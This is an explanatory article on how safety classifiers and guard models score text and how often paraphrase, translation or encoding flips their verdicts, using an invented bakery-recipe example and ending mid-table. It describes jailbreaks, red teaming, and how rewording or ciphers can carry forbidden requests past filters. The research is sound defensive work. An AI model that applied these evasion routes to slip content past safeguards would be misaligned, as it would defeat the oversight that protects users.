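# Learned safety classifiers and their approximate invariance to paraphrase and encoding

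## What safety classifiers do and why word filters fail

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores how harmful a text is and blocks it if the score is too high. Companies use these classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a safeguard separate from the chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares a classifier to an email spam filter, but for conversations.

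Developers want to block or allow a text based on its meaning. They want to block a request for help building a weapon whether it is written in English, Swahili or a private code, but answer a question about that weapon's history. Filters that search for forbidden words cannot do this. Classifiers that learn from examples come closer, but nobody can list in advance the wordings they will misclassify.

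### Where a classifier sits

A classifier can check a conversation before the main model answers, after it answers, or both. An input classifier reads only the prompt, and an output classifier reads only the reply. According to Google's guidance for developers, input filters often target prompts written to get around a product's content policies, while output classifiers catch replies that break those policies despite the main model's safety training.

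Chatbots display their replies piece by piece, and an output classifier can check a reply before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that computes a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If a score passes the limit, the system stops the reply at that point.

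Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, notes in work with the chipmaker NVIDIA that some products screen only prompts and others only replies. A filter that screens only prompts can miss an unsuitable picture that an image generator produces from a harmless prompt. One that screens only replies can miss a reply that looks innocent until it is read with the question it answers. To catch such replies, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, describes an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with its prompt.

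Using such checks in addition to the main model's own training is an example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence-in-depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that others still hold if one fails. Independence is hard to achieve here because two classifiers that learned from the same examples may well miss the same texts.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

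Suppose a bakery chain runs a customer assistant whose one rule is that nobody outside the firm may learn the chain's ginger biscuit recipe. A classifier gives each message a score *s* between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold *t*, and the system blocks every message with *s* ≥ *t*. The scores in this table are invented.

| Message | Breaks the rule? | Score | Result at *t* = 0.80 | Result at *t* = 0.40 |
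|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the full recipe | Yes | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Asks for the recipe in the form of a shopping list | Yes | 0.45 | Allowed: missed harm | Blocked |
| Asks whether the biscuits contain nuts | No | 0.55 | Allowed | Blocked: false positive |
| Asks when the shop opens | No | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |

The high threshold allows a forbidden request, which is a missed harm, or false negative. At the low one, a customer with an allergy gets no answer, which is a false positive. No threshold sorts all four messages correctly, because the question about nuts scores higher than the request for a shopping list. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so the developers have to improve the scores to reduce both.

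Google tells developers to expect both false positives and false negatives, and a test that counts only one of these errors is easy to pass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for language models that scores both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score.

Developers often start by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Even a rate that low matters when harmful requests are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, reports that only 0.04% of sampled prompts contained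 content about self-harm. Among a million such prompts, about 400 would concern self-harm. A classifier that caught all 400 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong.

A threshold has meaning only for the classifier it belongs to. Two research groups have used classifiers for a related purpose, removing dangerous material from a language model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold of 0.0105 for material related to biological weapons, and their filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02%. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose 0.939 for their own classifier. To tell which filter was stricter, one has to compare what each removed and let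 through, not their thresholds.

### Why lists of words fail

The bakery could skip the classifier and block every message that contains the words "ginger biscuit". This filter takes little work to build and run, anyone can inspect it, and it stops customers who ask outright. But it misses a customer who asks how to make the spiced cookies with the dark syrup, a request in Polish, and a request in which numbers stand for letters. All of these messages ask for the same thing, but the filter misses them because it compares spellings, while the bakery's rule concerns what a reader would learn from the answer.

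Adding entries to the list can block harmless messages. If the bakery adds "cookie", it blocks people who ask about the cookies on its website. The bakery can also translate or decode messages before the search, but only from the languages and codes that its developers thought of. A message that gets past the filter can do harm only if the language model behind it can interpret the message, and the model can often work out a request from a rewording, a translation or a simple code that the filter cannot match.

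Both failures are older than chatbots. In April 1996, the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Social media users have since developed substitute words, nicknamed algospeak, for topics they believe moderation software suppresses.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a much better list. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats, refined the result to 6,178 entries, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged on one test set were relevant, and only 44% on another that also included ordinary web documents. Irrelevant documents can share vocabulary with relevant ones, as advice to cover a cough to avoid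 spreading pathogens does with a virology paper. In the two-stage version of their filter, the list screens documents first, which takes little compute, and a learned classifier then judges the flagged ones.

The 98% is weak evidence that a filter would protect a chatbot, because scientists writing about viruses have no reason to avoid the standard terms, as someone trying to get past a filter does. Even a test made of attacks can mislead if its wording stays fixed. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared an input filter based on character patterns with a model's safety training and found that the two refused equally well on its collection of attacks. The paper cautions that phrase lists match keywords, not meaning, and that its results do not guarantee the same performance on reworded attacks.

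### What learning from examples changes

To build a learned classifier, developers collect texts, label each one harmful or harmless, and adjust the model's parameters until its scores fit the labels. They don't specify which words count. Training fits a boundary between the two groups, and the model classifies each new text by which side it falls on, even if the wording is new to it. Many classifiers start from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, so they may well represent a paraphrase similarly to its original.

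The two most relevant families of these classifiers are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which judge a text against a written policy, and constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples that a language model generates from a list of rules called a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A filter that blocks the word "mustard" would block both, but a classifier trained on enough labelled examples of each can learn to separate them.

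A learned classifier can also pick up misleading associations from its training data. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. They tentatively attributed this to the training data, in which 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful. In effect, the classifier was treating the phrase as a word filter would. To find more such phrases, the team deleted words from training examples for as long as the score stayed high. This shortened the examples from an average of 722 characters to about 16. Roughly 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was mostly responding to the right material. But a classification that can depend on so few characters may change if someone rewrites them. The team also found the classifier weak on misspellings, and only about 5% of its training samples were in languages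 other than English.

Adding training examples can fix this kind of fault. The same team wrote templates that applied one insult to either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, and labeled the two cases differently. They added 69,000 of these sentences to a training set drawn from public sources. The classifier's average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. The contrasting templates trained the model not to label a sentence hateful because of the insult alone or the group's name alone.

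Good test results do not establish how well a classifier will generalise to text unlike its examples. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of spotting material about weapons of mass destruction. On documents they had generated for the test, the best was a large language model with written instructions, which reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it caught everything harmful and flagged nothing else. But adding it as a second check on real training documents made the filter perform worse. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the generated ones.

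Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on several hundred generated prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones, but in real use it flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. Its overall accuracy in the test was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a much larger share than in ordinary chatbot traffic.

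One response is to train on more varied examples. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would fail on the same knowledge in another form, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and kept the original labels. Adding transformed copies of training examples is called data augmentation. Sharma and colleagues apply it to prompts and replies, using translations, paraphrases and the styles of known attacks.

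### Jailbreaks, red teams and bounties

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers worry less about jailbreaks that work for a single question than about universal jailbreaks, in which one strategy works for most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions in a row and could not check them. The criteria for a universal jailbreak vary. Sharma and colleagues define it as succeeding on the vast majority of questions in a domain, while the contest that Anthropic ran on the same system required detailed answers to all ten questions on a list.

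Red teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure them. Unlike a fixed benchmark, it lets testers see what the system blocks and change their wording until something gets through. A bug bounty opens this work to outsiders and pays them for what they find. In an early programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, when it made its bounty a permanent private programme.

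The people who enter these programmes look for texts that the training set lacks, and developers cannot include every possible rewording, translation and encoding. They train on many variants and count on the classifier to treat the rest the same way, a property researchers call invariance. How far does this training make a verdict depend on meaning alone, and is that enough to rely on?

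## What invariance to rewording means and what makes it approximate

If the bakery's classifier blocks a request for the ginger biscuit recipe in English, it should also block the request in Polish, in Morse code or in the form of a shopping list. To state this exactly, let *f*(*x*) be the verdict on a text *x*, either "block" or "allow", and let *t*(*x*) be the text after a transformation *t*, such as a translation. (The threshold now gets the letter τ.) A classifier is exactly invariant if

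*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every text *x* and every meaning-preserving transformation *t*.

A single counterexample refutes exact invariance, and *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a harmless one. On a scale where 1 means safe, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. No number of successful tests can prove exact invariance, because people can always write new texts and invent new codes.

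### Three weaker properties

A developer who gives up on exact invariance can aim for a weaker property. The three properties in this table require different evidence, although they sound alike.

| Property | Statement | What a benchmark can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Low flip probability | *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*) with probability at most ε, when *x* and *t* come at random from stated distributions | An estimate with a margin of error, if the test pairs are random draws from those distributions |
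| No flips on a tested set | *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every pair on a finite list | The whole property, by checking each pair |
| Bounded change in score | *s*(*t*(*x*)) and *s*(*x*) differ by at most δ for every *x* and *t* | Only that the bound fails, if one pair breaks it |

Pinneri and Louizos define "perfect semantic robustness" as giving the same label to a reply and all the paraphrases in its set. Because the set is finite, a tester can check this completely, but the result does not cover paraphrases outside the set.

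The tester needs random sampling to draw conclusions about untested texts. Suppose 300 randomly drawn pairs produce no flip. If the true flip probability were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%. This conclusion applies only to the distribution the pairs were drawn from, so random paraphrases of ordinary customer questions reveal little about deliberately disguised requests.

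A bound on how much rewording can change a text's score would make it possible to identify the texts whose classification could change. If no rewording can move a score by more than 0.1 and the threshold τ is 0.8, a text that scores 0.9 or more stays blocked, and a text that scores below 0.7 stays allowed. Rewording can change the decision only for texts between those scores. But establishing such a bound for all texts requires a proof.

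Some verdicts change even when the wording does not. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 models that check each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. They translated the user's request and left everything else, including the action, the same. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces between words, then subtracted the verdict changes this caused from those under translation. Without this correction, a tester would attribute to translation verdict changes that come from random variation or trivial changes in formatting.

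### Invariance is not accuracy

A classifier that allows everything or blocks everything is exactly invariant to rewording, but it is useless. Pinneri and Louizos found a milder form of this problem when they trained guard models to give every paraphrase in a set the set's average score. These models often changed their verdicts across paraphrases less than models trained by other methods, apparently because their scores had shifted towards "safe", and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell.

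A classifier can also be invariant to changes in a text because it doesn't use the text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger included a control, Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request, so the language of the request could not affect its verdicts. When the same model received the request, it gave the same verdict as the control in all 3,660 comparisons. It was also the strongest guard in the study, so ignoring the request did little harm to its performance on that benchmark. It might do more harm where the correct verdict depends on the request, for instance where a payment is fine only if the user asked for it.

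Flips are still useful evidence of error. If a text and its paraphrase have the same correct verdict, a flip means that exactly one of the classifier's two verdicts is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. When the verdicts agree, both may be right or both wrong. If a classifier errs on 3% of the original texts and 5% of the paraphrases, it will flip on between 2% and 8% of the pairs, depending on how often it errs on both texts in a pair.

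A flipped verdict can correct a mistake. ShieldAgent, one of the guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, changed its verdicts under translation more than most of the others did, but it wrongly blocked fewer harmless actions in each of the five languages than in English.

### Average cases, worst cases and repeated attempts

How much a 1% flip probability matters depends on who chooses the wording. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares several standards for image classifiers, which also apply to text. The average-case standard measures a classifier's average error over random variants of each input. Data augmentation usually trains for this standard. The worst-case standard counts an input as a failure if any allowed variant of it gets the wrong label. Training for the worst case makes classifiers more robust but tends to lower their accuracy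 on ordinary inputs.

Robey and colleagues propose a standard between average-case and worst-case robustness. They count an input as a failure only if the classifier mislabels more than a chosen share ρ of its variants. With ρ = 0.01, an input passes if the classifier is right on at least 99% of its variants. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) also distinguishes random from worst-case changes, and notes that finding the worst case typically takes a carefully designed attack. A random sample of paraphrases can easily miss the worst case.

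For the bakery's ordinary customers, the average case is a fair guide. They ask a question once or twice, in whatever words come to mind. Somebody who is after the recipe can keep trying. Suppose each reworded request has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, so 300 attempts all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

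1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the developers cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 26%, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to bring that chance back to 95%.

The same arithmetic affects published label flip rates, which count a text if any of its paraphrases flips. If each paraphrase had an independent 1% chance of flipping, the same classifier would have a label flip rate of about 5% in a test with five paraphrases per text and about 18% in a test with twenty.

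Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula for the risk that a language model gives at least one harmful answer. If each query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the overall risk across *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). They point out that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model handles billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the evaluation can therefore occur often in use.

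Real variants are not independent, however. Two paraphrases of one request share most of their content, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the other. Suppose each variant has a 10% chance of getting through for 10% of forbidden requests, and no chance for the other 90%. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 300 attempts almost every request in the first group has got through and none of the others has. A request picked at random therefore has about a 10% chance of success, compared with 95% if all attempts were independent.

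*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same effect in models that make repeated attempts at a problem. On any single problem, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough problems have success rates close to zero. A developer therefore cannot use a pooled rate of 1% to predict how many attempts it will take to get a particular request past the classifier.

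Rewording a request can greatly change how a model responds to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, with no attempt at a jailbreak. They estimated how likely several chatbots were to give a harmful answer to each. For one query, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. These figures are for chatbots, not classifiers, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger found a similar pattern in guards. A few long requests caused most of the changes in verdict under translation, and one Turkish request raised the share of the agent's steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

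The calculation also assumes that people choose each variant without using the results of earlier ones. Someone who sees which variants fail and adjusts the next one may need far fewer than 300.

### Paraphrase, translation and encoding

All of these definitions rely on the phrase "meaning-preserving", which is hard to define even for plain paraphrases. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that logicians require exactly the same meaning, while linguists accept approximately the same meaning. They call the looser kind quasi-paraphrases and list 25 ways to make one. For example, a school may say that its buses "seat" or "cram in" 40 students. The number is the same, but "cram in" sounds like a complaint.

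They also allow a writer to replace a specific term with a general one, or the reverse. Two annotators accepted 80% of the sentence pairs made this way as paraphrases, against 95% for synonyms. This kind of change matters a great deal for the bakery, because a reply that the biscuits contain "a dark syrup" reveals less than one that says "black treacle".

Developers who require exact invariance only for strict paraphrases cover few of the ways people reword things. Extending the requirement to quasi-paraphrases is sometimes a mistake, because a quasi-paraphrase can change the correct verdict.

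Paraphrasing software can also change how certain a statement sounds. Changing "the biscuits may contain treacle" to "the biscuits contain treacle", for example, can turn a guess into the disclosure of an ingredient. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues asked five language models to reword sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed in certainty from the original.

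How well a translation preserves meaning also depends on the language and the translator. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 trips through Thai, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Texts that went through French lost factual accuracy much more slowly.

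If a verdict changes under translation, the tester therefore has to rule out a bad translation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger required names, dates and amounts to stay unchanged, and had two other models check that each version still described the same task. Even with these checks, every guard whose verdicts changed at all showed more change under translation than under English paraphrase.

Encoding raises a different problem, because the result may mean nothing to someone who cannot decode it. Shannon observes in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that a single fixed transformation, such as Morse code, offers no secrecy, since an interceptor can reverse it. A cipher with a secret key is a family of transformations, one for each key. The sender uses key *k* to turn a message *M* into *E* = *T*ₖ(*M*), and a receiver who knows *k* reverses the step. An interceptor who knows the family but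 not the key has to work out which transformation the sender used.

A definition of invariance to rewording has to name a reader, because the same rewording can preserve meaning for one reader and not for another. Suppose two bakery employees agree that "the blue tin" means treacle. If one then says "two spoons from the blue tin", the other learns part of the recipe, but a stranger would not. For a prompt, the reader who matters is the chatbot, since it can act only on what it can decode. For a reply, it is the user.

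If the employees agreed on their code earlier in the same conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation could in principle decode the message, whereas an output classifier receives only a remark about a tin. This is one reason to use exchange classifiers. No classifier has the key if the employees agreed on the code outside the conversation, for example over lunch.

A reader can sometimes recover a coded message without the key. Shannon calculates that about 30 letters of English are usually enough to determine the solution of a cipher that replaces each letter with another, even though such a cipher has 26! possible keys. With 15 letters, many different messages remain plausible. Under what Shannon calls perfect secrecy, the coded text doesn't change the interceptor's estimate of how likely each possible message is, so a classifier that sees only that text has no basis for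 telling a forbidden message from an allowed one.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an impossibility result for output filters. It requires a filter that forbids a text to also forbid any reversible encoding of that text that the recipient knows how to decode. It assumes that the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and that the filter does not know which decoding the user has. For any reply the filter would allow, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that reply. The user might know that code, so the filter must forbid the reply too. The only consistent policies are therefore to forbid everything or to allow everything.

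The proof assumes that any possible code might be in use. A code that turns the biscuit recipe into a fluent weather report exists mathematically, but someone would normally need the recipe to construct it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually cannot tailor a code to a known reply, and that real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. A filter that blocks likely codes and ignores unlikely ones can still be useful, but it is not exactly invariant. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) obtains a related result for input filters, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

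### Rewordings that change the right verdict

Sometimes a change in wording should change a classifier's verdict. "What is the exact recipe for your ginger biscuits?" and "What are your ginger biscuits like?" share most of their words, but only the first asks for something secret, so a classifier that blocks both is too invariant.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this kind of error in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes to images that led people to classify them differently but left the classifier's answer the same. Some of the classifiers came with a correct proof that changes of that size could not affect their answers, even though the answers should have changed. They also found that defences against unwanted flips made this opposite error more common.

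Testing text classifiers raises a similar difficulty, because testers need a way to decide which rewordings keep the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model for this and checked it against human ratings. Of the sentence pairs the model accepted as equivalent, people had rated only about 64% as at least very similar. Keeping only the pairs on which the model was most confident raised this figure to about 92%, but those pairs included fewer than 7% of the ones that people considered very similar.

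In one of the paper's own examples of paraphrase, a guard model gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in and the first does not, so at least part of the difference in scores may be justified.

Dual-use questions, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, raise the issue of whether the asker's purpose is part of the meaning. "Which spices do you use?" could come from a home baker or from a competitor, and a classifier that sees only those words has to treat the two alike. If the competitor first writes "I want to sell copies of your biscuits. Which spices do you use?" and then deletes the first sentence, the deletion makes no difference under the bakery's actual rule, which protects the recipe from everyone outside the firm. But it would remove the only evidence of a violation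 if the rule were against helping competitors.

Pinneri and Louizos note that many guard models receive both the prompt and the reply but are instructed to classify only the reply's safety, to keep the user's intentions from affecting the verdict. A paraphrase of the reply then only has to preserve what the reply discloses.

One way to fix the definition is to say that a transformation preserves meaning if it doesn't change the correct verdict under the policy. A perfectly accurate classifier is then invariant. But a tester has to know the correct verdict for both versions, and people are most likely to disagree about the verdict on borderline texts.

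### A chain from harmful to harmless

Even careful judges can run into trouble if they look at one rewording at a time. Consider these questions to the bakery's assistant:

1. What is the full recipe for your ginger biscuits, with exact quantities?
2. What is the recipe for your ginger biscuits, with rough quantities?
3. What goes into your ginger biscuits, and roughly how much of the main ingredients?
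4. What goes into your ginger biscuits?
5. What are the main ingredients of your ginger biscuits?
6. Which common allergens do your ginger biscuits contain?
7. Do your ginger biscuits contain nuts?

The bakery wants to block the first question and answer the last. Each question is close to the one before it, and if a step seems too large, we can add more questions in between. If the classifier gives the same verdict to both questions in every neighbouring pair, then *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂) = … = *f*(*x*₇), and it must block all seven or allow all seven. To block the first and allow the last, it must give different verdicts to at least one pair of neighbours.

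This is a version of an ancient puzzle about heaps, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make it one, so a million grains are not a heap either. Some philosophers reply that there is a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. Others say that in borderline cases there is no fact about whether something is a heap. Whichever view is right, a classifier with a threshold has a sharp boundary, and two very similar questions can fall on opposite sides of it.

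The argument does not rule out invariance to exact paraphrase. If each text in a chain means exactly the same as the one before, the last means the same as the first, so the chain cannot lead from a forbidden request to a permitted one. Near-paraphrases cause the problem because their small differences in meaning add up. Limiting how much the score can change at each step does not solve it. If each step can move the score by at most 0.05, going from 0.95 to 0.05 takes at least 18 steps, and one of them still crosses the threshold.

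Repeated rewriting can produce such a chain by accident. When Belem and colleagues had a Claude 4.5 model paraphrase medical sentences, 20% of them expressed more certainty after one round and 40% did after five. If a developer repeatedly paraphrases training examples but keeps their original labels, some of the labels may no longer fit.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves the same conclusion for classifiers with numerical inputs. Unless such a classifier gives every input the same answer, some input lies so close to a boundary that a tiny change alters the verdict. The proof does not carry over directly to text, which does not vary continuously, but a chain of near-paraphrases plays the role of continuous change.

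Two papers relax the requirement that neighbouring inputs always get the same verdict. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a third answer for inputs whose verdict the model cannot certify. Neighbouring inputs may then get different answers only if one of them gets this third answer. The bakery could similarly send borderline questions to an employee. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stable verdicts only for inputs that the classifier labels with at least a chosen level of confidence.

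Pinneri and Louizos make a similar distinction by reporting separate flip rates for texts that the guard model first scored as confidently safe, confidently unsafe or ambiguous. A flip near the threshold may occur because the text is hard to classify, but a flip from a confident score more likely means that the model was responding to the wording.

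## How moderation and guard models judge text, and how often rewording changes the verdict

Most safety classifiers are either moderation models or guard models. A moderation model scores each text on every category in a fixed list of harms. A guard model takes a written policy along with the text and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Both are usually trained on one labelled text at a time, with a penalty for wrong verdicts but no separate penalty for scoring two wordings of the same content differently.

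### Moderation models

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a moderation classifier from a small GPT model that had already learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. They replaced the final layer, which makes that prediction, with eight small networks, each of which scores text for one category. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the worst cases of sexual content, hate and violence.

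Eight scores still have to become one verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the highest score when they compared services of this kind with their own model:

*s*(*x*) = max(*s*₁(*x*), *s*₂(*x*), …, *s*ₙ(*x*)).

Under this rule, a rewording gets a blocked text through only if it brings every category score below the threshold, but it can get a harmless text blocked by raising just one score above it.

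Harmful texts are rare in ordinary traffic, so people labelling a random sample spend most of their time on harmless ones. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. They scored a large random sample of real traffic, then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the chosen texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection. For threatening hate, the rarest category, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%.

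This method can miss harmful texts with unfamiliar wording. If the classifier gives such a text a score of 0.02, the text is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so only the random part of the selection can pick it up.

For self-harm and other rare categories, the team also had GPT-3 write examples from templates. The templates varied the narrator, the kind of text and the writing level. One told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", so that the classifier could not rely on that phrase to recognise the topic. The classifier got worse when the team added twice as many unchecked synthetic examples as it had labelled ones.

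OpenAI's team also tried to train for a kind of invariance directly. Public datasets contain mostly short posts, while OpenAI's traffic was longer and looked different, so the team added a training penalty that pushed the model to represent the two sources alike. With only public data, the penalty raised the score for detecting self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic to the training set helped far more, raising the score to 0.621 without the penalty and 0.632 with it.

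### Guard models

To add a rule about its new gingerbread, the bakery would have to train a moderation model further on labelled examples. If it used a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, it could try writing the rule into the model's input instead.

That input has four parts. An instruction says whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's replies. Then comes the policy, a numbered list of categories that describes what is and isn't allowed in each, followed by the conversation and the required format of the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the categories that the text violates. The probability of that first token supplies a score:

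*s*(*x*) = P("unsafe" | instruction, policy, conversation, format).

Developers can compare this probability with a threshold, as with any other classifier. The probability depends on every token in the input, so even a small change in wording can change it.

Inan and colleagues made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They used three-quarters of a set of 13,997 prompt-reply pairs, in which Meta's red team had labelled the prompt and the reply separately. They augmented this data by varying the policy while keeping the conversation the same. In some copies they deleted categories that the text did not violate, and in others they deleted all the categories it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. This augmentation trains the model to follow the policy it receives, but not to treat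 a paraphrase like its original.

On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on a ranking metric and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, with 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Each did better on data labeled under its own policy. Adding a few examples to the written policy raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's data to 0.872 without further training.

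### Guard models since 2024

Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It uses 14 hazard categories and supports eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and also judges images. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuning the result to classify content, according to Replicate's *meta/llama-guard-4-12b*.

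A newer version of a guard model can be worse at a given task. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares guard models by F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100. On seven sets of English prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 79.4 and the newer Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On replies in many languages, they averaged 65.8 and 53.4, respectively.

The Qwen team trained its guard models on more than 1.19 million examples. To keep the models from judging a prompt by its sentence structure, the team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones built the same way, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. These pairs teach the models to notice when one important word changes. To cover more languages, the team also machine-translated examples into 15 languages, which teaches the models to ignore a change of language. It checked the translations with software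 and by manually reviewing samples.

Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial". To find training examples for this label, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one more likely to answer "unsafe" than the other. They labelled an example controversial when the two models trained on the other half disagreed about it. A developer can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

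The choice of mode strongly affects benchmark results. On the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The Qwen team's reported averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. This overstates how well the model would perform in practice, because a developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers.

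OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes another recent design, two open-weight models that reason through a developer's policy before answering and show their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle topics and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier, when label quality matters more than speed. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger model's accuracy as 46.3% and the smaller one's as 43.6%. Both beat GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, but despite reasoning through the policies, each got at least one wrong in more than half of cases.

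### Flip rates for six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often rewording a reply changes a guard model's verdict. They used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to reply to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The same model then paraphrased each reply and discarded the paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Six guard models scored the original replies and the remaining paraphrases. The researchers sorted the original replies into three bands by safety score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). For each band, they calculated the label flip rate, the share of replies with at least one paraphrase that got the opposite verdict.

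| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
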